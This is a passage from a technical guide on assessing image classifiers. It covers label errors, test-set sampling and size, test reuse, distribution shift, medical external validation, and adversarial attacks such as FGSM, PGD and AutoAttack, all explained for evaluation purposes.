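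ImageNet-A is an exception. Its makers kept web images that ResNet-50 misclassified when choosing among only 200 classes. Guo applied a similar rule to ImageNet's validation images and found that 24% of the images it kept were mislabelled, where the general trend predicted 60%. With all 1,000 classes available, the rule kept 6.9% of the images, and 28% of those were mislabelled. With 200 classes, it kept only 2.3%, but the share of wrong labels stayed about the same. The restriction removed confusions with the other 800 classes, which seem to have been about as common for correct labels as for wrong ones. ImageNet-A's makers then also selected clear pictures by hand. One annotator checked 200 of the published images and found wrong labels in 10% of those they could decide, no more than in ImageNet itself. But 60 images were too unclear to decide, so the true share could be anywhere from 7%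 to 37%.

Wrong labels affect absolute scores more than rankings. When Guo accepted only the classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found in ImageNet-Hard's images, the order of 103 models barely changed. But on the 5,735 images that at least 50 classifiers got wrong, 36 other models averaged 22%, compared with 44% on the 444 of those images that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled class.

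A hospital can use the same effect to find label errors by asking radiologists to recheck the X-rays where the classifier and the label disagree. But rechecking only those can never lower the score, because it misses the cases where the label is wrong and the classifier agrees with it. The radiologists should also recheck a random sample of the agreements, without seeing the classifier's answer. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) proposes using confidence sequences for such audits. These are confidence intervals that stay valid however often someone looks at them during the audit, so the radiologists can stop as soon as the result is precise enough.

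### Which images are in the test set

Even perfect labels are of limited use if the test images differ from those the classifier will be used on. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) points out that most image collections are not random samples. Their makers choose the classes, and perhaps the number of images for each, then take whatever they can easily get from search engines or willing photographers. Statisticians call this a convenience sample. It is likely to overrepresent sunny scenes, posed faces and wealthy countries.

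Suppose a hospital takes 20,000 X-rays a year and tests a classifier on the 10,000 that are easiest to retrieve. The classifier is right on 84% of these and on 76% of the rest. Its true accuracy is 80%, so the test is off by 4 points. That is also the typical error of a random sample of just 100 X-rays. In simplified form, Goldman and Tsotsos's formula for the size of the error is

error = r × √((N − n) / n) × σ

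where N is the number of images in the population, n is the number tested, σ is the standard deviation of the classifier's results (0.4 when it is right 80% of the time), and r is the correlation between an image's being in the test set and the classifier's being right about it. In the example r is 0.1, and the formula gives 0.1 × 1 × 0.4, or 4 points.

Random selection keeps r close to 1/√N. The size of the population then cancels out, and the error depends almost entirely on n. Other ways of selecting images don't guarantee this, and in a large population even a tiny correlation causes a large error. If the 10,000 test images came from a population of 2 million, an r of only 0.01 would cause an error of more than 5 points. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a non-random survey of 250,000 people that was about as accurate as a random sample of 10. Adding more images selected the same way narrows the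 confidence interval around the wrong number. Nobody can calculate r from the test set alone, because that requires knowing how the classifier does on the images outside it.

Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that test sets have little statistical basis as evidence of safety, and recommend examining how a model makes its decisions instead. They are right that a convenience sample supports no guarantee, but most test results could still be roughly accurate, since r may happen to be close to zero. Researchers who examine a model's decisions also have to do so on particular images, so they face the same sampling problem.

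A random sample is possible in some settings. Goldman and Tsotsos give the example of collecting every X-ray taken at one hospital in a year. If X-rays change little from year to year, these can serve as a random sample of the next year's. The result applies only to that hospital, which is enough to support the sample claim. The hospital could draw X-rays at random from its own recent records, including those that are awkward to retrieve.

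If the hospital can't do this, it can reweight the results. Suppose 90% of the test X-rays come from fixed scanners, where the classifier's accuracy is 95%, and 10% from portable scanners, where it is 80%. The raw accuracy is 93.5%. If the emergency department takes 40% of its X-rays on portable scanners, the weighted accuracy is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 80%, or 89%. This correction works only if selection within each group doesn't depend on how hard the X-rays are to classify. It also can't correct for images that had no chance of getting into the test set, such as those from a scanner that saves its files elsewhere.

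### How many images are enough

With a random sample and correct labels, the remaining uncertainty is easy to calculate. If a classifier is right on a share p of n independent images, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) either side of p. For a measured accuracy of 80%, this gives:

| Test images | Uncertainty either way |
| --- | --- |
| 133 | 6.8 points |
| 642 | 3.1 points |
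| 10,000 | 0.8 points |
| 50,000 | 0.35 points |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many images. The images also have to be independent. Ten X-rays of the same patient give the hospital less information than one X-ray from each of ten patients, so the hospital should count patients rather than images, or use a method that accounts for multiple images from the same patient.

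If a claim sets limits for each group, the test set needs enough relevant cases even in the smallest group. Suppose the classifier's true sensitivity for patients aged 65 or over is 95%, and it passes only if the whole confidence interval lies above 90%. With 100 pneumonia patients in this group, it would pass only 44% of the time (exact binomial calculation), even though its true sensitivity is above the limit. With 250, it would pass about 80% of the time. If one X-ray in ten shows pneumonia, finding 250 cases takes about 2,500 X-rays from this group alone.

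The formula fails when a test finds no errors, because it then gives an interval of zero width. The *rule of three* covers this case. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n images is (1 − e)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when e is about 3/n, so with 95% confidence the error rate is no higher than about 3/n. An error-free test on 3,000 images shows only that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the classifier makes one error, the limit rises to about 1.6 in 1,000.

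Safety standards can be much stricter. Goldman and Tsotsos list the International Electrotechnical Commission's limits for parts that work on demand, which range from one failure in 10 uses to one in 10,000. Showing that a classifier meets the strictest limit would take 30,000 test images without an error. They also cite a limit for road vehicles of one failure in 100 million driving hours. Even if a car's classifier judged only one image an hour, showing that it meets this limit would take 300 million error-free test images. The labels would have to be just as accurate. If 1% of labels are wrong, a flawless classifier will appear to make about 30 errors in 3,000 images, so the test can't show an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

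### Using the same test set repeatedly

All these calculations assume that nobody used the test images to choose the classifier. Suppose a developer tries 20 networks, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and reports the best test score. If the networks' errors were independent, that score would average about 86.5% with 133 test images but only 80.3% with 50,000. Networks tend to fail on the same images, so the inflation is smaller.

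Using test images this way is common. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, note that the official example code for the programming library PyTorch keeps whichever version of a network does best on the ImageNet validation images. To measure the harm, they trained 36,000 models on five tasks. For CIFAR-10, they tried 30 random combinations of training settings on each of eight network designs and selected the best combination either by test score or by score on separate validation images. They repeated this 30 times. Selecting by test score raised the measured accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points, less than the standard deviation between repetitions (0.21 to 0.29 points), and the ranking of the eight designs stayed the same.

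The inflation was larger, between 1.3 and 2.8 points, on a language task with only 2,767 examples in all, which is closer to the size of a typical hospital test. Comparisons also became unfair when only one of the competing models had this advantage, and 18 of 40 models then overtook a rival. Random search is a mild form of reuse, and a developer who studies each result before choosing the next experiment could inflate the score more.

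Evidence from heavily used benchmarks is also fairly reassuring. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that thousands of teams on the competition site Kaggle have tuned their models against public leaderboards, yet the public rankings still predicted the rankings on hidden data well. One possible reason, described in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), is that a test with many classes is harder to exploit by trial and error. A pneumonia classifier has only two classes, so it gets less of this protection.

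The safest course for the hospital is to keep its test images away from the developers and use them only once. If it must test several versions, it can limit how much each test reveals. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes a leaderboard that releases a new score only when the improvement is significant. It also proposes a stricter method for AI agents that improve themselves against a benchmark. This method gives the agent only a pass or fail result for each change, and divides the permitted risk of error in advance among all possible sequences of decisions.

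### Differences between training runs

A confidence interval from the test images describes one trained network and does not measure how much the result would change if the developers trained the network again. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, analysed 1,000 copies of a small CIFAR-10 network that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy averaged 48.7% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the worst copy was 8 points below the median. Testing on more images would not remove this spread, because the copies' true accuracies differ.

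This matters most when someone claims that one training method is as good as another. In two comparisons by Knopov and Shvai, ten matched pairs of runs were enough to show that the methods were equivalent to within one percentage point. Two pairs would have shown it only 2% to 4% of the time. Yet researchers often conclude that methods are equivalent after two or three runs, treating the lack of a significant difference as evidence of no difference.

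Large ImageNet networks vary less, as D'Amour and colleagues found with ResNet-50. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a similar study in which the best and worst of 50 copies were half a point apart, which researchers widely regard as a significant difference. However, picking the best copy may not help, because in another study the paper cites, copies that did better on one test set did no better, on average, on a second.

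A hospital assessing version 2.1 of a classifier is testing one fixed set of weights, so it doesn't need to know how other trained copies would have scored. But because scores vary between copies, the sample claim no longer applies once the developers retrain the network, even with the same images and settings.

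## Testing accuracy when the images change

Even if the developers never change version 2.1 again, the X-rays it receives will change. Staff may position patients differently, a software update may alter the contrast, or a colder winter may bring in older patients. To find out how much such changes affect accuracy, assessors test the classifier on a second set of images that shows the same classes under different conditions. How they obtain these images determines what they can conclude.

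### Collecting the test set again

The mildest shift in test images is unintended. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set called ImageNetV2 by repeating the steps that had produced ImageNet's validation images. They searched the photo site Flickr again, considered only pictures uploaded in a similar period, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions. They then drew 10,000 pictures from those that passed.

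Accuracy on the copy was typically 11 to 14 percentage points lower. ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Given the number of images, chance can explain about one point of the drop. Ten years of tuning networks on the same validation images does not seem to explain the rest, because the newest networks would then have lost the most. They lost slightly less than the old ones, and the ranking hardly changed. The remaining explanation is small differences in the pictures themselves. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly.

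A slightly different standard for accepting pictures can change accuracy by ten points, even when the source and the instructions stay the same. A developer can still use ImageNet accuracy to rank networks, but should not expect the same figure on new photographs. A hospital can test a classifier the same way by drawing a fresh sample of X-rays a few months later.

### Altering images by computer

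A new collection differs from the old one in many ways at once, so to study one change at a time, researchers alter images they already have. The standard example is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released in 2019. It applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity. The types cover noise, blur, weather (such as fog and snow) and digital effects (such as pixelation and JPEG compression). The objects and labels stay the same, so any loss of accuracy comes from the corruption.

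Hendrycks and Dietterich summarise the results as the *mean corruption error*. If E(s, c) is a network's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its error for that corruption is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] for the network ÷ [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] for AlexNet

and the mean corruption error is the average of CE(c) over the 15 types. Suppose a network's error rates in increasingly thick fog are 20%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 60%, which add up to 175, and AlexNet's add up to 350. The network's corruption error for fog is then 50%. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the corruptions that are hard for every network from dominating the average. The drawback is that 50% means "half as many errors as AlexNet", which tells a user nothing about how many images the network will get wrong. A claim should state the plain accuracy at a given severity.

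A good score on corrupted images is weak evidence of robustness to other shifts. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) notes that robustness to artificial shifts does not necessarily carry over to natural ones. Developers can also, perhaps without meaning to, train models on images similar to those in the test. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, cite a finding that several training methods did well on ImageNet-C only because their altered training images resembled its corruptions.

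Testing with corrupted images is more useful when the corruptions are likely to occur where the classifier will be used. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) altered images of tissue in eleven clinically realistic ways and tested twelve pathology foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on such images. These models were more robust than ordinary convolutional networks, but mid-sized ones were at least as robust as the largest, so a hospital choosing between them has little reason to assume that the largest is the safest.

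### Drawings, odd viewpoints and new sites

Other test sets contain new pictures of ImageNet's classes in unusual forms. ImageNet-Sketch has sketches, ImageNet-R has renditions such as paintings and sculptures, and ObjectNet has photographs of objects in unusual positions and from unusual angles. These sets test whether a network recognises an object without its usual texture, background or viewpoint.

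Accuracy scores on different test sets are hard to compare when the sets have different numbers of classes. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists the accuracy of one of OpenAI's CLIP models as 63% on ordinary ImageNet images, 42% on sketches, 44% on ObjectNet and 69% on ImageNet-R. The ImageNet-R score doesn't mean that CLIP is better at paintings than at photographs, because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes and so offers fewer wrong answers to choose from. A fair comparison restricts the ordinary images to the same 200 classes. The same problem may partly explain why vision-language models lost no accuracy on unusual renderings in Hesse and colleagues' study, since three of its five test sets come from an experiment with just 16 broad classes.

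For shifts that occur in practice, researchers withhold whole places or periods from training. WILDS is a collection of such datasets, three of which Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) describe in *Accuracy on the Line*:

- Camelyon17 asks whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the test patches come from a hospital that supplied no training images.
- iWildCam asks which animal set off an automatic camera, and the test photographs come from cameras at new locations.
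- FMoW asks what a satellite image shows. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018, and the score is the accuracy in the worst region of the world.

These tests resemble deployment more closely than tests on sketches do, but a new camera site changes the angle, the light and the background at once.

### Absolute or relative accuracy

Suppose network A's accuracy falls from 85% on ordinary images to 60% on shifted ones, and network B's falls from 76% to 57%. A keeps 60/85, or 0.71, of its accuracy, and B keeps 57/76, or 0.75. B is more robust by this relative measure, but A is more accurate on both ordinary and shifted images, so a user should prefer A whatever the mix.

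Hesse and colleagues report relative accuracy to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. This is reasonable for studying training methods, but relative accuracy is the wrong measure for a pass mark, and it is more misleading when there are few classes. A two-class network whose accuracy falls from 90% to 50% has a relative accuracy of 0.56, but if the classes are equal in size, it now does no better than random guessing. The hospital's claim should set limits on absolute performance under each condition. It can also include relative accuracy to show how misleading the ordinary score would have been.

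### When ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

For many shifts, a model's ordinary accuracy closely predicts its accuracy on the shifted images. Miller and colleagues compared the two for more than 3,000 models. They plotted each model as a point, after rescaling both accuracies with the probit transform, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. On several shifts the points lay almost exactly on a straight line, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. The share of the variation explained by the line (R²) was 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for the satellite images. Changing the architecture, the length of training or the number of training images moved a model along the line but not away from it.

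It follows that a network may do better under a shift simply because it is a better network. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore measure how far a model lies above the line:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − accuracy the line predicts from ordinary accuracy

Recht and colleagues fitted a line for ImageNetV2 in plain percentages: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2. The line predicts 66.7% for ResNet-152, which scored 67.0%, so the model's effective robustness is a negligible 0.3 points.

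A model can have high effective robustness and still be a bad choice. Suppose a special training method lowers a network's original accuracy from 76% to 60%, and its accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 64% to 55%. On the line, an original accuracy of 60% corresponds to 46% on ImageNetV2, so the network's effective robustness is about 9 points, even though the method made it worse on both sets. For this reason Taori and colleagues also report *relative robustness* (not the same as relative accuracy), the change in shifted accuracy that the method causes, which here is −9 points. Few of the 204 models they tested in 2020 did well on both measures. CLIP later reached high effective robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the kind of images CLIP learned from, and reports that using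 more images of the same kind made no difference.

The linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy after a shift breaks down on Camelyon17, where models with 95% accuracy at the known hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, and strongly altering the training images only reduced it. The relationship is also weak for some kinds of added noise, and for wildlife networks trained from scratch (R² of 0.54, against 0.88 for those pre-trained on ImageNet). *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse it, so that the models with the best ordinary accuracy do worst after the shift.

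Even if accuracy on shifted images follows a perfect straight line when plotted against accuracy on the original test images, finding that line requires testing classifiers on shifted images. A hospital cannot work out from a supplier's test results alone where the line lies, or whether there is one.

### Whether the model has already seen the shift

All these tests depend on the shifted images being new to the model. That was a safe assumption when networks learned only from ImageNet's photographs. CLIP and many later models learn from hundreds of millions of web images, including many sketches, paintings and blurred snapshots. Two experiments with LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, measured how much this matters, and their results appear to disagree at first.

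Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues found near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was right on about 35% of the sketches that had no close match in its training data and on up to 69% of those that had a duplicate. The researchers then took a de-duplicated half of LAION-400M, added ImageNet's training images, and removed the 8.3 million of 201 million images that were closer to a test sketch than anything in ImageNet was. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. A network trained on ImageNet with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to score about 14%. The pruned model's effective robustness was therefore still about 31 points, so near-copies of the test images explained little of CLIP's advantage.

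However, removing the sketches that resembled a test sketch left millions of others. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, trained classifiers to tell these apart, and kept only the 57 million images that were almost certainly natural. They trained one CLIP model on these images and compared it with models trained on equally large sets that contained renditions.

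| Training images (57 million each) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on them by almost half but barely changed accuracy on natural images. The loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so more data of the same kind probably would not fix it. To recognize a dog in a sketch, CLIP needs to have seen sketches, though not one of that particular dog. This is compatible with the earlier experiment, whose pruned collection still contained at least 11 million renditions.

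Whether the overlap with the training data matters depends on the claim. If a museum wants to sort drawings, a model trained on millions of drawings is a good choice, and its ImageNet-Sketch score is fair evidence of its accuracy once duplicates are removed. But that score cannot support a claim that the model will stay accurate under changes absent from its training data, such as a scanner released next year. Before using a benchmark to support that kind of claim, assessors should find out what the model was trained on, which many developers do not publish.

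### LAION-C and the comparison with people

One remedy is to invent distortions that are rare on the web. Li, Klein and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C no longer serves its purpose, because noisy, blurred and foggy pictures are easy to find in LAION. Their replacement, LAION-C, applies six artificial distortions at five strengths to ImageNet photographs sorted into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. They tested 58 vision models, as well as two chat models from 2024, and had 19 people classify the same kinds of image in a laboratory.

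To check that the distorted pictures were still recognisable, the researchers also trained a large vision transformer on the distortions. It had scored 99.8% on the undistorted photographs.

| Distortion | Accuracy before this training | Accuracy after | Best model against best person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small pictures replace the tiles of the image (mosaic) | 45% | 81% | Similar |
| Bent vertical lines replace the image | 51% | 94% | Similar, but people win at full strength |
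| Strips and colours shift sideways (glitch) | 70% | 97% | Similar |
| Squares alternate in brightness | 88% | 98% | Model far ahead |
| Geometric shapes cover the image | 64% | 90% | Model far ahead |
| Patches of other images cover it (stickers) | 25% | 67% | Model far ahead |

The gains show that the distorted images kept enough information to be classified, and that the benchmark would quickly lose its value if models were trained on its distortions.

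A few years earlier, people had beaten every model on distorted images by a wide margin. The new result compares the best of many models with the best of 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture, so it does not mean that a typical classifier recognizes images better than a careful observer. The models and the people also tended to fail on different images. Error consistency, which is 1 when two observers err on exactly the same images and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, ranged from 0 to 0.4.

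Viewing conditions account for some of that difference. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an older comparison in which people saw each image for a fifth of a second. Blurring the images before giving them to a CLIP model raised its error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37, possibly because the eye cannot take in fine detail so quickly. For a hospital, different errors are useful because a radiologist who reads the same X-ray may catch what the classifier missed.

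### External validation in medicine

Medical researchers use the term *external validation* for testing a model at an institution that supplied none of its training images. *Hetairos is a histology-based artificial intelligence model* (Jin, Shmatko and colleagues, 2026) reports a large recent example. Hetairos predicts 102 subtypes of brain tumour from scanned tissue slides. The researchers trained it on slides from Heidelberg and tested it on 1,796 slides from nine outside cohorts in seven countries. Its accuracy was 75% on held-out Heidelberg slides and 68% on the outside slides.

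Hetairos lost 7 points of accuracy, about 6 of which can be explained by the larger share of uncertain slides. The share on which its confidence was 0.5 or less rose from 30% to 45%. Accuracy within each group hardly changed, falling from 88% to 87% on the confident predictions and from 46% to 45% on the others. A laboratory that sent uncertain slides for molecular testing would have more of them to send, but could rely on the rest about as much as Heidelberg could. Classifiers do not always behave this well, so their confidence needs to be tested separately when the images change.

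Other external validations went worse, often in ways that accuracy understates:

| Classifier | Result at home | Result elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skin cancer on tissue slides | Accuracy 96.5%, sensitivity 99.1% | Helsinki: 90.0% and 87.8%. Radboud, in the Netherlands: 92.4% and 80.7% |
| Skin lesions in photographs | Vienna: accuracy 81.7%, melanoma sensitivity 45.2% | Barcelona: 65.2% and 18.6% |
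| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | Guangzhou: accuracy 97.9% | Qatar and Bangladesh: accuracy 79.5%, sensitivity 99.4%, specificity 59.4% |

The figures in the top row come from *Detection of basal cell carcinoma on whole-slide images from Mohs micrographic surgery*. At Radboud, accuracy fell by only 4 points, but the share of cancers missed rose from 1% to 19%. The other two rows come from *NeuroPlast*. Its pneumonia classifier would meet the sample claim's limit on missed cases but not its limit on false alarms, since it flagged 41% of healthy patients and the claim allows 20%. It still ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.949, so a new threshold, chosen on some local X-rays and tested on others, might let it meet both limits. In *Breast Cancer Hormone Receptor Status Determination from H&E-Stained Biopsy Images*, the system's AUROC for the protein HER2 was 0.4955 at a Japanese hospital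 with a different scanner. That is no better than chance, so a new threshold would not have helped.

Pathology models seem prone to this because hospitals stain and scan tissue differently and the models pick up the difference. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong and colleagues (2025) found that all ten foundation models they examined strongly encode which medical centre a slide came from. When classifiers built on these models mistook one cancer for another, it was typically because slides from the same centre resembled each other. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later analysis of 20 models found none fully robust. Correcting the colours of the slides and then adjusting the models' features did not remove the losses in accuracy.

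A successful external validation can also be weaker evidence than it seems. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* reports that 75.8% of the studies it reviewed included one, but many used data from nearby institutions or data processed in a similar way. The number of sites matters as well as the number of images. If a classifier fails at one hospital in five, a test at two randomly chosen hospitals has a 64% chance of missing the problem, and a test at nine has a 13% chance, however many images each hospital supplies.

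### Choosing shifts from the operational domain

An assessment should start from the operational domain and list what can vary within it, whereas most published evaluations use whichever shifted test sets already exist. For the sample claim, the list would include fixed and portable scanners, the patients' age and sex, the season, the technician, and the exposure and compression of the image. It would exclude sketches and hospitals in other countries. It would also exclude new scanners, because the claim stops applying once one is bought.

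For each item, the hospital should collect real X-rays if it can and group them by scanner or month. If real examples are too rare, it can alter ordinary X-rays by computer, using strengths it has measured on its own equipment.

If performance drops when the scanner changes, the patients may be part of the reason, because those who need a portable scanner are often sicker. Pathologists can isolate the scanner's effect by scanning the same slides on two machines. Radiologists cannot justify a second dose of radiation just for a test, but they can compare patients of similar age and severity of illness, or scan a test object on both machines to measure how the images differ.

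Generated images can be used to test classifiers in conditions nobody has photographed. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) used a language model to add details to a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". They generated a picture from each version and discarded pictures in which an object detector could not find the dragonfly. They then kept the picture that was hardest for a ResNet-50 to classify and repeated the process up to three times. Accuracy fell by about 45%, even for much stronger models that were not used in the selection.

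That figure is not an estimate of accuracy in use. The search keeps pictures that models get wrong, so some of them may have wrong labels that the object detector missed. Some of the scenes are also unlike anything a classifier would plausibly be used on, such as a dragonfly on a porcelain teacup surrounded by tiny orbiting planets. The search is better for finding possible causes of failure. If several models fail whenever a second object touches the main one, the assessors can collect real photographs of that situation and measure how often the classifier gets them wrong.

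## Testing against adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that someone computes to make a classifier err. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robustness to such perturbations, lists a standard network that classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly. After an attack that changes each colour value by at most 3% of its range, the network classifies none of them correctly.

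### When this test belongs in an assessment

The test is necessary if somebody may gain by altering images, or if the claim covers the worst case. An insurer that uses a classifier to assess photographs of damaged cars needs it, because claimants supply the photographs and want a large payment. In the hospital's sample claim, nobody obviously gains from changing the order in which radiologists read X-rays, so the hospital could reasonably leave the test out.

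An attacker may have no use for small perturbations. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* argues that papers on defences have mostly been about "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. A dishonest insurance claimant, for example, could photograph a different car. A small perturbation helps only if the picture must still look like the original to a person or another check.

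The test also seems to have little bearing on ordinary use, since a camera is very unlikely to produce such a carefully computed change by accident. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues reply in *RobustBench* that work on small perturbations has also improved generalisation and robustness to other kinds of change. Their own figures only partly support this. They tested four networks on CIFAR-10 images with thick artificial fog. The standard network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Averaged over all types of corruption, the best network trained this way beats the standard one by 82.8% to 73.5%, though it was also trained on extra images. On ImageNet-C, a resistant network scores 36.1% and a standard ResNet-50 scores 39.5%. A classifier that has to work in fog should therefore be tested on foggy images.

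### The threat model

A threat model states which changes the attacker may make, how large they may be, and what the attacker knows. Most tests scale the colour values to run from 0 to 1 and measure the size of a change in one of two ways:

- The L∞ size is the largest change to any single colour value. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to 8 of the 255 steps between none of a colour and all of it.
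- The L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It allows a large change to a few values or a tiny change to many.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.74, so the usual L2 limit of 0.5 permits much less change overall.

A *white-box* attacker knows the network's weights, and a *black-box* attacker can only submit images and see the output. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends assuming that the attacker at least knows the architecture and training method and can submit images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that nothing justifies assuming the attacker is unaware of the defence, and that testers should adapt their attacks to it. A defence does not make the classifier more robust if it only slows an attack from one second to ten.

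### How an attack computes the perturbation

Training changes the weights to lower the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, L the loss and ε the L∞ limit. The gradient ∇ₓL gives how fast the loss rises as each colour value increases. The attack keeps only the sign of each entry, then moves every colour value by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

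Such tiny changes work because their effects add up. Suppose the horse logit's lead over the car logit is a weighted sum of 150,000 colour values, with weights of 0.001 or −0.001. Moving every value by 4/255 in whichever direction reduces the lead cuts it by 150,000 × 0.001 × 4/255, or about 2.4, which is enough to overturn the lead of 2 in the horse example at the start. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically shift the lead by only 0.006, so a test with random noise can't replace an attack.

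In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so one large step may miss. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

If a step moves a colour value more than ε from the original, the clip function sets it back to the limit. With a limit of 8 and steps of 2, a value that starts at 100 out of 255 can climb to 108 in four steps. It then stays there unless the gradient changes sign. PGD usually starts from a random point within the limit. For a closely related attack, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used 20 steps of 0.15 × ε.

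*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after the attack. A successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists, but an attack can also miss one, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value.

### When a weak test looks like robustness

If a developer multiplies all the logits of the horse network by 100, its answers stay the same, but the probability of "horse" gets so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. The loss and its gradient then become zero, so FGSM and PGD have no direction to follow. The network appears perfectly robust, although the same perturbations would still fool it.

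This is called *gradient masking*. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) explains that developers can cause it, deliberately or not, by removing the gradients, making them too small or adding noise. Training a network on FGSM images, which takes less computation than using PGD, can also cause it. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that networks trained this way with a limit of 12/255 had 80% accuracy on ordinary images but 0% under stronger attacks.

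Those stronger attacks were AutoAttack, a set of four that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual cross-entropy loss;
- the same method aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss that divides one difference between logits by another, so that multiplying the logits by 100 has no effect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
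- Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and uses no gradients.

An image counts towards robust accuracy under AutoAttack only if the classifier labels it correctly after each of the four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its variety, its fixed settings and its automatic checks that the attacks have run long enough. Fixed settings matter because developers who choose their own attack may choose a weak one, even unintentionally. In *Catastrophic Overfitting*, one method's robust accuracy was 51.3% under 50 steps of PGD but 42.4% under AutoAttack.

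AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. One network on RobustBench adds a new type of block to an existing network, which seemed to raise robust accuracy from 66.6% to 71.3%. Accuracy fell to 64.2% when testers tried perturbations computed on the original network, showing that the block had made the network harder to attack directly but no more robust. Similarly, an add-on called MeanSparse seemed to raise the CIFAR-10 record from 73.7% to 75.3%, but an attack that used a smooth substitute for the added operation lowered it to 73.1%.

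For this reason, Croce and colleagues accept only networks that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and do not solve an optimisation problem for each image. A classifier that breaks these rules needs an attack designed for it. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describe several signs of masking:

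| What a sound test should find | Sign of gradient masking |
| --- | --- |
| PGD fools somewhat more images than FGSM | FGSM fools more, or robust accuracy collapses under PGD |
| Attacks that use gradients beat attacks that don't | Square Attack succeeds where PGD fails |
| Attacks on the network itself beat perturbations computed on a similar one | The borrowed perturbations work better |
| More steps or a higher limit fool more images | Robust accuracy barely changes |
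| With no limit on size, the attack always succeeds | Some images survive |

### Adversarial training and the current leaders

The main defence is *adversarial training*. For each batch of images, the training program first runs an attack such as PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. In symbols, it looks for the weights that minimise the average of

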